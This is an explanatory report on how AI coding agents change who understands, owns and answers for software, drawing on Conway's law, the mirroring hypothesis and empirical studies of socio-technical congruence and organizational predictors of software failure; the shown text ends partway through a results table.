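# How AI coding agents change who understands, owns and answers for software

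## Coding agents and the meaning of accountability for code

A coding agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a software task by itself, editing files, running tests and proposing the result as a change. The best-known products of this kind, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, date from the first half of 2025. Before then, people wrote, or at least accepted, every line of a program. Besides the code, an organization had somebody who knew why the program worked the way it did, would look after it, and could be questioned when it failed. Agents supply the code, and researchers have some measurements of how far they disrupt this understanding, maintenance and accountability, but much is still argued over.

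### From assigned task to running software

Programmers write software as text, called source code, and keep it in a repository, a shared set of files with a history of every change. Many repositories are on GitHub, a code-hosting site owned by Microsoft.

Suppose an online shop's checkout page rejects customers with an apostrophe in their surname. Someone reports this as an issue, an entry in the project's to-do list, and a developer takes it on. She creates a branch, a parallel copy of the code that she can change without affecting anyone else's work. She edits a few lines and saves them as a commit, a set of edits recorded with her name, the date and a short description. When the fix looks ready, she opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that her colleagues can discuss, approve and merge into the shared code. The pull request page compares the old code with the new, line by line.

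Opening the pull request usually starts automated checks that build the software, run the project's tests and look for style errors or known security holes. A test is a small piece of code that might, for example, submit an order in the name of O'Brien and signal a failure if the page refuses it. Tests catch only the problems somebody thought to test for, so a change can pass all of them and still be wrong.

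A colleague then reads the change in a step called code review. He can ask why she did it this way, request alterations, or approve it with one click. Merging then adds her branch to the main version, from which everybody's later work starts. Many teams configure GitHub to block the merge until a colleague has approved the change and the checks pass. Deployment puts the merged code on the machines that customers use. If the apostrophe fix has broken the invoices, the shop will probably find out at this stage.

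A coding agent goes through the same stages. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a large language model running in a loop with access to tools. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a description of the task. The model may reply with a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request (in some configurations only after the user agrees), adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is complete. To fix the apostrophe bug, an agent would search the repository for the checkout code, edit it, run the tests, read the error message and edit again.

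According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), GitHub Copilot's agent is assigned an issue and opens the pull request itself, while Devin accepts tasks through Slack or a web page. Many agents also write the commit and its message, and add a line naming themselves as co-author, though users can turn that line off. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a case in which Copilot received an issue, submitted a pull request with a detailed description, and answered a human reviewer's comment with another commit and a reply.

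In that example, a person may have first read the code at the review. Sometimes there is no record of even that review. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, cite a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agent-authored pull requests have no recorded human review. Agents have also started to approve changes. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, found one vendor whose documentation describes an agent that approves changes below a risk threshold set by the customer.

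Code completion, the older form of AI assistance, is a much smaller intervention than a coding agent. It predicts the next few words or lines at the cursor, and the developer accepts or ignores them. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), the unit of work is tokens and lines for completion and whole features or tickets for agents, with tools that write a function or a file on request in between. The human role shifts from choosing suggestions to setting goals and permissions and reviewing the final change. The paper lists the main risk of completion as "minor distraction" and the main risk of agents as unintended changes to the repository or infrastructure.

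Code completion never guaranteed understanding, since developers can accept suggestions they have only half read. But a person was present for every line, decided where it should go, and put a name on the commit. An agent's change may have no such person behind it, or a developer may have required the agent to ask before each action and watched it throughout. An agent's name on a commit doesn't show which happened.

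### Accountability, and three questions about code

Governance researchers mostly use a definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, which Farrag and Saber restate. It is narrower than the everyday sense, which is close to blame. Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum has the right to question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

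For the checkout fix, the actor is the developer who wrote it, or perhaps the colleague who approved it. The forum is the reviewer before the merge, and after a failure it may be a manager, a customer who lost money, or a court. Any element of the relation can be missing while the others are in place. For example, a log showing who clicked "approve" identifies an actor, but nobody has explained anything yet. As Farrag and Saber point out, an approval on a pull request shows that somebody with the authority to approve did so, but not what that person understood. This was already true when people wrote all the code.

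Agents change the actor's side of accountability. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, argue that commits, reviews and blocked merges all presuppose an author who stays with the change and can answer questions about it later. Once an agent's session ends, no colleague remains to ask. Both work for JFrog, a software company, and propose a signed logging format to fill the gap, so they have some interest in the gap looking large. One fair reply is that harnesses usually keep a transcript of the session, although the commit does not normally point to it. Another is that human authors forget. A developer asked about two-year-old code often has to reread it and work out what she must have meant, which a new agent session can also do.

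These replies partly address the need for explanation, but not the need for consequences. A developer has a job and a reputation to lose, and a forum can use these to impose consequences on her. It can't do the same to an agent session that has ended, so accountability can exist only if some person or organization stands in the actor's place.

Who understands the code, who owns it and who answers for it are therefore separate questions. Understanding code means being able to explain what it does and why, and to predict what a change would break. Software researchers use "owner" to mean the person or team that makes most of the changes to a component and has the job of maintaining it, which has little to do with copyright. Answering for code means being accountable for it in Bovens's sense.

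For most of the history of software, the person who wrote a component tended to be its expert, its maintainer and the one called when it failed. With agents, these roles can fall to different people. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research in which developers felt less ownership of code as agents became more autonomous. They also cite an analysis of agents' terms of service, which assign legal responsibility for the generated code to the human user. A developer may therefore have to answer for code that she does not regard as hers and has not fully read.

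### How much code agents write

The broadest count of agent use comes from Robbes and colleagues, who searched 128,018 GitHub projects on 21 February 2026 for traces of agents, such as instruction files, co-author lines and characteristic branch names. Each project had at least ten stars (user bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. The search left out copies of other projects and any without recent activity. In 15,467 projects, there were files that pointed to an agent, or settings telling the repository to ignore such files. Another 12,951 had neither, but did have commits or pull requests from agents. Together these make 28,418 projects, or 22.20% of those searched.

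That is their conservative estimate. The high one uses the finding that only 61.03% of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits. If commits reveal the same proportion of users among the 112,551 projects without agent files, the true rate there would be about 18.9% (11.51 / 61.03) instead of the detected 11.51%. That would mean roughly 21,220 projects instead of 12,951, and a total of 28.66%. Robbes and colleagues call this "a very rough approximation", which seems right, since nobody can check how many users hide every trace. False positives seem to be a small problem, since two annotators found very few in samples of about 400 each of files, commits and pull requests.

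The share has risen fast. The same team's *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated it at 15 to 19% in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early April 2026 it was 26 to 33% for the original set of projects, and 72 to 76% for 12,794 projects that began after August 2025. Many of the new projects build tools for AI agents, so their developers are hardly typical.

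These figures count each project once, however much agents contributed to it, so they don't measure the share of code that agents wrote. In the February data, among projects with agent files and at least ten later commits, about 27% had no commit that the researchers could attribute to an agent, and about 18% had agents involved in more than a fifth of commits.

AIDev, the dataset behind much of the research on agent-authored pull requests, counts proposed changes, whether or not they were merged. The version that Li and colleagues published in 2026 holds 932,791 pull requests from five agents (Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) across 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. For 33,596 of them, in repositories with more than 100 stars, it also includes the review comments, the edits and the sequence of events. The dataset is a rich source on what happens to an agent's change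 after it is proposed, but it is poorly suited to estimating how common such changes are because, as *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) notes, it includes a repository only if a recognized agent has been active there.

Two other features of AIDev affect every study that uses it. Codex accounts for 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests in the detailed subset, so averages across agents there mostly reflect Codex. The collection also stops in the summer of 2025, which is a long time ago for this technology.

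On 22 April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, stated that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it, up from 50% the previous autumn. The figure covers one company's private code and does not separate complete changes made by an agent from lines suggested by a completion tool. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites it alongside a survey by the software firm Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The survey relies on individuals' recollection, and "significantly assisted" is a looser test than "generated". Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA* (2026) reports that by October Pichai was saying the percentage was no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality.

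METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of agents' tasks by how long a skilled person would need to finish them. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which it succeeds half the time. The agent usually finishes much sooner than the person would. METR's original chart showed the length of task that leading models complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updates this work with tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America reports that gains continue on tasks with checkable answers, while models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new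 evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

The trend is more certain than the task length estimated for any one model. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Work inside companies is also messier than a test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that agents' scores drop substantially when the work is graded as a whole rather than by an automatic score. For accountability, the half of the attempts that fail matters as much as the half that succeed. METR's tasks come with a reliable way to tell the two apart, but a company has to rely on the project's tests and whoever reviews the change.

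Google's percentage could rise even if no new GitHub projects adopted an agent, and METR's time horizon could double even if agents opened no more pull requests. None of these figures shows whether a person understood the code.

### From coordination to accountability

There is a long-standing claim that the structure of software comes to resemble the communication of the people who build it. If the shop's invoices read customer names from the checkout page, the developer who changes the checkout has a reason to talk to whoever maintains the invoices. An agent can edit both parts in one session, so that conversation may never happen. Such conversations are one way people learn about code they did not write. With fewer of them, fewer people may understand how the parts fit together, a reviewer may miss an error that a better-informed one would have caught, and after a failure the forum may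 find nobody able to explain the change.

Any step in this chain could be wrong. An agent that reads both parts and runs the tests for both might handle the dependency better than two busy people would have, so understanding could decline without errors increasing. Even then, the question of who can explain the code would remain. Agents' changes may also contain more errors simply because the models make mistakes, not because of poor coordination. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by counting bugs in agent-written code. They would also need to know who or what wrote each change, who talked to whom about it, and who understood it when it was merged.

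## Whether software takes the shape of the organization that builds it

Programmers usually call this idea Conway's law, after Melvin Conway, a computer programmer who argued for it in a trade magazine. *How Do Committees Invent?* (Conway, 1968) is about design in general, including weapons and legislation as well as programs. The Harvard Business Review had rejected the paper because, as Conway later recalled, its editors thought he had not proved his thesis. Fred Brooks named the law when he cited it in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects.

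### Conway's argument

Conway first argues that nobody can divide a project among teams without some idea of its parts. A manager who gives an online shop's checkout to one team and its invoices to another has already decided that they are separate. This division rules out some designs before anyone has drawn them, because they would require people to communicate who have no channel for it.

He then compares two diagrams. One shows the system, with a dot for each part and a line between any two parts that exchange information. The other shows the organization, with a dot for each design group and a line between groups that coordinate. If a line joins two parts, the groups that designed them must have agreed on an interface, which specifies what passes between the parts and in what form; otherwise, the groups had nothing to negotiate. So each part corresponds to a group, and each line between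 parts to a line between groups. The diagrams are identical if every part had its own group. If one group built several parts, those parts become a single dot on the organization's diagram.

This shows that the diagrams match, but not that the organization came first. For that, Conway also has to assume that many designs could meet any given requirement. An organization that can't easily change who talks to whom will then tend to arrive at a design that suits its existing lines of communication. One of his examples is a research contractor with eight people to write two compilers (programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions). Five people worked on the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three worked on the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three.

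Conway expected larger organizations to show the effect more strongly. The number of possible pairs of people grows roughly with the square of the headcount, so 8 people make 28 pairs and 100 people make 4,950. Managers have to restrict who talks to whom so that people can get work done, and the software's design then reflects those restrictions.

The proof is weaker than it looks, and Conway himself put the word in quotation marks. In a footnote he concedes that the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation. Almost any working program obeys the law if one team can negotiate just by reading another's documentation and conforming to it, but if the teams have to talk, the law could be false and has to be tested. The proof also has a gap when the groups never spoke. Colfer and Baldwin (2016) point out in *The mirroring hypothesis* that two parts may still have a latent dependency,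 which nobody has negotiated and which can make the system fail. The shop's invoices may rely on the format of a customer's name even if the two teams have never met.

### A module as an assignment of responsibility

Conway took the parts of a system more or less as given. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked how to choose them, and defined a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". His example is a small indexing program that takes lines of text, produces every version of each line that can be made by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order.

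Parnas divides this program in two ways. The first follows the order of processing, with separate modules to read the text, rotate the lines, sort them and print them. All of these modules depend on how the text is stored in memory. The second gives each module a design decision to hide from the others, a principle he called information hiding. Only the storage module depends on how the text is stored, and the other modules get characters from it by position. If the programmers later decide not to keep all the lines in memory at once, they have to change every module in the first division but only the storage module in the second.

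The groups also need to talk less with information hiding. They mainly have to agree on the names of some functions and the data each one takes, and can start independent work much earlier. With the division by steps, they have to work out the shared table formats together, which Parnas considered a major part of the job.

He adds that the two versions might be identical once assembled into a running program, though different people would need to know different things about each. Parnas meant responsibility for doing the work, and he does not discuss who answers for a failure. Still, his modules would help a forum in Bovens's sense, because if one group holds a design decision, the forum would know whom to ask why it was made that way.

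### A project split between Britain and Germany

Herbsleb and Grinter (1999), in *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code*, examined what happens when a project's communication channels are poor. Both worked at Bell Laboratories, part of Lucent Technologies, and they studied a Lucent department building a telephony product at an established German site and a new British one. In ten interviews, managers and technical leads named integration, the assembly of the finished components, as one of the hardest parts of working across sites. Herbsleb and Grinter held eight more interviews about integration and read the project's documents.

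Lucent had split the architecture so that no component crossed sites, much as a reader of Conway might advise. But the components still depended on each other, and the developers tried to manage these dependencies largely through documents. The integration plan had 40 steps and, according to the developers, changed weekly. The interface specifications left out details such as message types and assumptions about performance, and each team filled the gaps in its own way. Teams also wrote simulators to stand in for components they didn't have yet, which hid the conflicting assumptions until the developers connected the real components.

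The board that approved code changes had a related problem, because almost all its members came from one site. As the other site's code grew, nobody on the board could predict how a change would affect that code, and the other site's developers had to deal with the resulting faults. The board did not notice this for a long time. The problem largely went away once an architect from the other site joined the board.

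Much of the conversation lost in the split between sites was unplanned. In one chat, two co-workers found out by accident that they had contradictory ideas about which circuit board would carry a certain chip. They settled it in minutes, but neither had known of any reason to ask. One developer estimated that people at one site could resolve the discussions for a small change within an hour, while across two sites this would take about a day for a trivial change and several days or more for a nontrivial one. The difficulty of communicating directly affected the code, because some developers responded by making the smallest edits they could, regardless of the best design, for fear that a mistake would be hard to repair.

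Herbsleb and Grinter studied one project, relied mostly on participants' memories, and had no single-site project for comparison. The British site and the product were both new, and many of the people were working in a second language, so distance can't explain all of the project's problems. The study also didn't measure the structure of the code, so it is better evidence for the mechanism behind Conway's law than for the law itself.

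### Open-source and single-team products compared

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) measured the code in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*. They paired open-source programs, written by contributors scattered across organizations and countries, with programs of similar function written by small teams, mostly at one company and one location. If Conway is right, people who rarely meet should produce code with fewer connections between its parts.

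MacCormack and colleagues measure a program's propagation cost, the average share of its files that a change to one file could affect. They trace function calls, in which code in one file runs code in another. Suppose the shop's invoice file calls the checkout file, which calls a file of customer names. A change to the names file could affect all three files, a change to the checkout file could affect two, and a change to the invoice file could affect only itself. That is 6 possible effects out of 9, so the propagation cost is 67%.

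| Product | Open-source version | Single-team version |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| Operating system, closer match in size | Linux, 7.2% | XNU (Apple), 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

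The single-team product has the higher propagation cost in every row, by a factor of 2.3 to 6.1. (The abstract mentions a factor of up to eight, which doesn't match any one pair.) The number of direct calls doesn't explain the gap. StarCalc has a lower density of direct calls than Gnumeric, but its calls form longer or more tangled chains.

Gnumeric's code is unusually connected for an open-source program, and MacCormack and colleagues looked into why. One person had made almost 40% of its changes and four people about 70%. For the Apache web server, the figures were under 7% and under 25%. They conclude that Gnumeric was open source in name but written by a small, close-knit group, as the law would predict. That may well be right, although they looked for this explanation only after seeing the anomaly. Spreadsheets may simply need more connected code, since StarCalc also has the highest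 figure in its column. In a footnote, they suggest that Gnumeric's tangled design may itself have put contributors off, in which case the code shaped the organization.

MacCormack and colleagues estimated about a 3% probability that all five product types would come out the same way by chance. But their sample was limited to the code they could get, since few companies let outsiders see theirs. They also didn't test whether the more modular programs had fewer faults.

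### How often the pattern holds

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies that examined both technical dependencies and organizational ties in software, cars, aircraft and much else. The mirroring hypothesis is their name for the claim that the two match. They count shared workplaces and shared employers as ties, as well as communication, so some of the supporting evidence has little to do with who talked to whom.

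Of the 142 studies, 68 examined whether the match exists. Of the 50 that covered firms and industries, 35 (70%) found mirroring, 11 (22%) found partial mirroring and 4 (8%) found none. Three of those four concerned software. The other 18 studies looked at open collaborative projects, most of them open-source software. Ten of these (56%) did not find mirroring, 5 found it and 3 found it partially, though Colfer and Baldwin regard one of the ten as flawed.

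This only seems to contradict the matched pairs, because the studies measured different things. MacCormack and colleagues compared how closely the parts of each program were connected. Many of the studies that found no mirroring examined whether particular people kept to particular modules, and found that they did not. Core developers worked all over the code, and temporary groups formed around a problem and then dissolved. A scattered community can write modular code without giving each module to its own group.

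The remaining 74 studies asked whether mirrored organizations perform better, and 64 of these concerned firms. Some produced more than one finding. Mirrored firms did well in 21 cases and badly in 6, while unmirrored firms did well in 13 and badly in 10. This is weak evidence for mirroring. The counts can't give a success rate, because management scholars tend to study successful companies, and successes outnumber failures by 48 to 16 in the sample. Whether a mismatch leads to faulty software is a separate question. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili's *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* found that organizational measures identified failure-prone parts of Windows Vista better than measures of the code did.

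### Breaking the mirror, and getting stuck in it

Open-source developers can often coordinate without talking because they can all see and change the same code. A contributor reads the program, submits a change and sees the result, and the tools let others restore an earlier version if the change goes badly. Colfer and Baldwin call this kind of coordination stigmergy, in which workers decide what to do next by looking at the current state of the work, as social insects do. It only works if each person can choose well without knowing what the others are about to do. Colfer and Baldwin found evidence of it mostly for small contributions. The core contributors, who look after the system as a whole, still talk to each other frequently.

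An explicit interface can also replace conversation, but only once people understand the dependency well enough to write it down. Chrysler gave a supplier written specifications for the windshield wipers of the Jeep Cherokee, but the supplier misunderstood some of them and the design failed. The companies started again with face-to-face meetings and daily phone calls. *Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis* reports a consistent finding from 100 components and supply relationships at three air-conditioning firms, where buyers and suppliers of loosely coupled components shared less information if the component's architecture was stable.

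Ten of the studies describe firms that performed badly after dividing their work into modules before they knew all the dependencies. Colfer and Baldwin call the opposite mistake the mirroring trap. A firm organized around its current product has nobody whose job crosses the old boundaries, so it fails to notice a better way to combine the parts. Makers of photolithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips, lost their lead this way. In another case, engineers relied on working relationships from an earlier aircraft technology, and design flaws grounded two fleets.

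Their remedy is partial mirroring, in which people know about more of the system than they work on. All 20 firm studies that examined it reported good results, though the bias towards successful companies applies here too. The strategy is expensive because firms pay people to understand things they do not build. The Lucent board lacked that knowledge until the architect joined it.

### Which causes which

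In 1967 the organization theorist James Thompson, apparently independently, reached much the same idea as Conway, but with cause and effect reversed. People whose tasks depend on each other need to communicate, so a sensible organization groups them together. In a 1996 passage quoted in *Architectural Correspondence or Architectural Misting*, Sanchez and Mahoney similarly wrote that organizations design products, but "products design organizations" too. Colfer and Baldwin observe that management scholars tend to treat the technology as fixed and the organization as adjustable, while engineers tend to do the reverse, though both can be changed with some effort.

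The matched pairs don't settle the question. MacCormack and colleagues offer two explanations and think both are probably at work. One is that developers who sit together can easily use each other's work, so their code may become entangled without anyone intending it, while volunteers who never meet make fewer connections. The other is that the founders of open-source projects may choose modular designs on purpose, since a newcomer can't contribute to a program that makes sense only as a whole. Volunteers may also pass over tangled projects, so that only modular ones grow large enough to study.

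If the organization shapes the code, a manager can arrange teams to get the architecture they want, which software managers call the inverse Conway manoeuvre. Conway similarly advised organizing a design effort according to who needs to communicate. Herbsleb and Grinter recommend giving different sites the most architecturally separate parts, and splitting only products that people already understand well. Colfer and Baldwin list four cases in which a system architect made mirroring an explicit goal, and all four did well, but this is a small number from a sample that favours successes. Colfer and Baldwin also describe four companies, including Sony and Black & Decker, whose close-knit teams deliberately built modular products that did not resemble their own organization, so Conway's word "constrained" is too strong.

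Conway himself saw a weakness in the manoeuvre. Who needs to talk to whom depends on the current design. The first design is rarely the best, and teams arranged around it may make it harder to replace.

### Which mechanisms depend on human limits

All of this evidence is about people. Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring as a way to save attention, and note that simple systems don't need it because anyone can understand them. What counts as simple depends on the reader, so an agent that can understand the checkout and invoice code together has less need for a boundary between them.

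The obstacles at Lucent were also mostly human. People did not know whom to call, were on holiday, or held back information because they feared their site would close. None of this would hold up an agent, which might even have caught some of the faults. Developers there made informal agreements about interfaces, for example that one component would check all the data it sent to another. These agreements were usually undocumented, and a reader could infer them only from the code. An agent could quickly see that the receiving component does no checks, but not whether the developers had agreed on this or somebody had forgotten. Other faults were not in the code. One tester, told to leave a field blank, typed the word "blank" into it, and nobody found the problem until weeks later, when a developer travelled to the tester's site and watched.

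The two sides of an interface have to match whether people or agents write them, and someone or something still has to find latent dependencies. Agents could also make code less modular. If volunteers write modular code partly because poor communication keeps them from easily reaching into each other's work, an agent with access to every file is more like the close-knit team and may produce the same tangled code. Managers can instruct it to respect module boundaries, and they have more reason to if people need to understand the code.

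In a footnote, Colfer and Baldwin consider tasks given to machines. They would count tending the machine as a person's task and look for ties between the people, though some researchers have since proposed extending Conway's law to the agents themselves. Under Colfer and Baldwin's approach, a developer who directs agents on both the checkout and the invoices becomes a single dot on Conway's diagram, and the organization mirrors the code perfectly. Conway could assume that the people at that dot knew both parts, because they had designed them, but this developer may not have read the code for either.

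## Measuring mismatches between code dependencies and team coordination

Conway's law is a claim about whole organizations. To test whether mismatches between code and communication lead to errors, researchers have to identify which people should be coordinating but aren't. Marcelo Cataldo, James Herbsleb (who had co-written the Lucent study) and their collaborators devised a measure called socio-technical congruence, which is the share of the pairs of developers who need to coordinate that do. *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013) gives the formula and applies it to two large commercial projects.

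### The formula

The calculation starts from two tables of numbers, or matrices. The task-assignment matrix, TA, has a row for each developer and a column for each file, with a 1 where the developer changed the file and a 0 elsewhere. The task-dependency matrix, TD, has a row and a column for each file, and each cell holds the number of times those two files changed together as part of the same piece of work. Multiplying them gives the coordination requirements, CR:

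CR = TA × TD × TAᵀ

TAᵀ, the transpose of TA, is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The result has a row and a column for each developer. The value in the cell for two developers comes from pairing every file one changed with every file the other changed, then adding up how often the files in each pair changed together. If the total is above zero, the two developers have a coordination requirement.

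Another table of people by people, CA, records who actually coordinated. Then:

congruence = (pairs above zero in both CR and CA) ÷ (pairs above zero in CR)

The diagonal of each table, where a developer meets herself, does not count, as Wagstrom and Herbsleb (2008), in *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence*, specify.

Suppose Ana edits a shop's order file, Ben its payment file and Chen its report file. The history of the three files looks like this:

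| | Orders | Payments | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Payments | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Reports | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The order file has changed nine times, four of them together with the payments file and two together with the reports file. Ana edits only the order file, Ben only payments, and Chen only reports, so the coordination requirement is 4 between Ana and Ben, 2 between Ana and Chen, and 0 between Ben and Chen. If only Ana and Ben talk, one of the two pairs that need to coordinate does so, and congruence is 1/2.

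If Ben and Chen start having lunch together every day, congruence stays at 1/2, because it ignores conversations between people whose files don't depend on each other. Suppose instead that Ben starts editing the report file as well as the payment file. He and Chen now work on the same file, which has changed three times, so they have a coordination requirement too. Only one of the three required pairs is talking, so congruence falls to 1/3, although nobody talks any less than before. The size of a requirement makes no difference, since the 4 and the 2 both count as "above zero", and one short message from Ana to Ben counts as much as a weekly meeting. If nobody's files depend on anyone else's, the formula divides zero by zero and there is no score.

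### Why shared history beats function calls

Cataldo and Herbsleb filled in the dependency matrix using the history of changes rather than function calls between files, because their earlier work had found that change history predicted coordination needs significantly better. They tentatively suggest that it captures how pieces of code are related in meaning.

The shop's order file might save prices to a database that the report file later reads. Neither file calls the other, but if Ana switches from storing prices in dollars to storing them in cents, Chen's report will show sales a hundred times too high. Making this change properly requires editing both files, so they appear together in the version history. Relying on calls can also overstate the need to coordinate. Dozens of files may call a function that formats dates, but if nobody has changed that function in five years, its author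 and its users have little to discuss.

A new file has no shared history to count. Some changes touch many files for trivial reasons. Wagstrom and Herbsleb left out every change to more than 20 files because nearly all of these changes were chores such as updating copyright notices. The counts also depend on how a company divides up its work. At one of the two companies, people tended to define a task as at least a week's work, mainly because of European labour regulations, and bigger tasks usually link more files.

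The matrix is most likely to miss latent dependencies, which nobody has noticed yet. If developers changed the price format without updating the report, the two files would not appear together in the history until someone traced the wrong totals.

### Failures and delays at two companies

| | Data-storage company | Automotive company |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Distributed storage system, first four releases | Embedded software for vehicles |
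| Period | 39 months | 65 months |
| Developers | 114 in 8 teams | 380 in 37 teams |
| Sites | 3 in North America | 8 in Europe and India |
| Code | About 5 million lines | About 7 million lines |
| Resolved change requests | 8,257 | 4,170 |

Cataldo and Herbsleb chose these companies because they differ greatly. The storage company was young and had a new product, while the automotive company had a mature platform and well-defined procedures. At both, each change request represented one unit of work, such as a defect to fix or a feature to add, and scripts linked each request to the files developers edited for it.

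They traced coordination in four ways. Structural congruence counts two developers as coordinating if they belong to the same team, and geographical congruence if they work at the same site. Both measure only the opportunity to talk. For the storage company, they could also see who had commented on the same change request and who had discussed it in the company's internet chat channels. Three readers who did not know the research questions went through the chat logs by hand. On a shared sample of a tenth of the requests, they produced the same network 98.2% of the time. The automotive company did not allow instant messaging, and its distributed engineers relied on telephone and email, which the researchers could not trace, so they could use only the team and site measures there.

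To measure failures, the researchers recorded whether developers had to change a file to fix a defect reported after release. The automotive company seldom had such defects, since they typically mean recalling vehicles, so there the researchers used defects found in integration and system testing. They gave each file the median congruence of the requests that involved changing it. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to separate the contribution of congruence from that of file size, lines changed and several measures of how the file depended on others.

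At both companies, files with higher structural congruence were less likely to fail. At the storage company, moving from the lowest observed congruence (0.156) to the highest (0.421), with everything else at its average, cut the estimated probability of failure by 18.6%. At the automotive company, moving from 0.009 to 0.891 cut it by 7.6%. These reductions are relative, so a file with a 50% chance of failing at the lowest congruence would have about a 41% chance at the highest in the storage company and 46% in the automotive one. Working at the same site made a significant difference only at the automotive company. Higher congruence in the storage company's chat channels and request comments also went with fewer failures. That analysis used the 2,375 requests with chat data, and the results were consistent when the researchers repeated it without chat on all 8,257 requests.

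The effect is small compared with that of the code's own structure. One control variable measures how much the files that change together with a given file also change with each other. Going from its lowest to its highest value reduced the estimated probability of failure by 71.6% at the storage company and 90.4% at the automotive one. A manager would learn much more about a file's risk from how its dependencies cluster than from whether the right people share a team.

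Productivity was the number of days it took to resolve a request, counting only the time it was assigned to a developer. At both companies, higher structural and geographical congruence was associated with shorter times, after controlling for the size of the change, the teams' workload, the developers' experience and whether they worked at different sites. At the storage company, higher congruence in chat and comments was also associated with shorter times. Each effect was small, but together the congruence measures ranked as the second most important factor at the storage company and the third at the automotive company, behind the various kinds of experience. Adding the two measures common to both projects improved the models' explanatory power by 6% at the storage company and 14% at the automotive company.

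### Requirements that keep moving

Cataldo and Herbsleb calculated structural congruence, the fit between team structure and the work, for every half-year and found that it declined significantly in both projects. Geographical congruence stayed roughly level. New dependencies kept arising between components that different teams looked after. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the inverse Conway manoeuvre to fix the architecture by arranging the teams once.

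In an average month, a developer at the storage company had 27.2 coordination requirements, of which 2.9 were new since the month before. At the automotive company, 5.3 of 25.8 were new. In some months, over 30% of requirements were new. At the storage company, these spikes came from work on core features that involved more components than usual. Among the new requirements that crossed team boundaries, 18.2% at the storage company and 15.1% at the automotive company joined people whose work had not overlapped for three months. Such people have little reason to expect that they need to coordinate.

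At the storage company, 18 developers made half of all the modifications. As their work increasingly crossed team lines, they became good at reaching the right colleagues through chat and comments. The other developers used the same tools but never reached comparable levels of congruence. Cataldo and Herbsleb conclude that outstanding developers owe part of their performance to social skill. But this pattern also weakens the case that coordination itself prevents failures. Someone who has worked on a system long enough to know whom to ask probably also makes fewer mistakes for other reasons. The productivity models account for experience, but the failure models don't include a measure of it.

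### The organization chart as a predictor

If the organization matters, it should be possible to predict failures from the chart of who reports to whom, without any record of conversations. Nagappan and colleagues tried this on Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code in 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up the finished product. From Microsoft's personnel records and the history of edits they calculated eight measures for each binary:

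| Measure | What it captures | Worrying when |
|---|---|---|
| Number of engineers | People who edited the binary's code and still work for the company | High |
| Number of ex-engineers | People who edited it and left before release | High |
| Edit frequency | Total number of edits | High |
| Depth of master ownership | How far down the chart one finds a person whose group made over 75% of the edits | Near the top |
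| Percentage of organization contributing | Size of that group relative to the larger organization around it | High |
| Level of organizational code ownership | Share of edits from the organization that owns the binary | Low |
| Overall organization ownership | Share of the binary's editors who belong to the owner's group | Low |
| Organization intersection factor | Number of organizations that each made over 10% of the edits | High |

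In their invented example, 32 engineers made 250 edits to a binary. One manager's group made 190 of those edits, or 76%, and because that exceeds three-quarters, the manager counts as the binary's owner. If the edits had been spread more evenly, the owner would have been someone higher in the organization chart, possibly too senior to know the code.

The outcome was whether a binary was prone to failure in the six months after release. Nagappan and colleagues built a statistical model on two-thirds of the binaries and tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this with 50 random splits. They also built rival models from measures that researchers had used before:

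| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Code churn (how much the code changed) | 78.6% | 79.9% |
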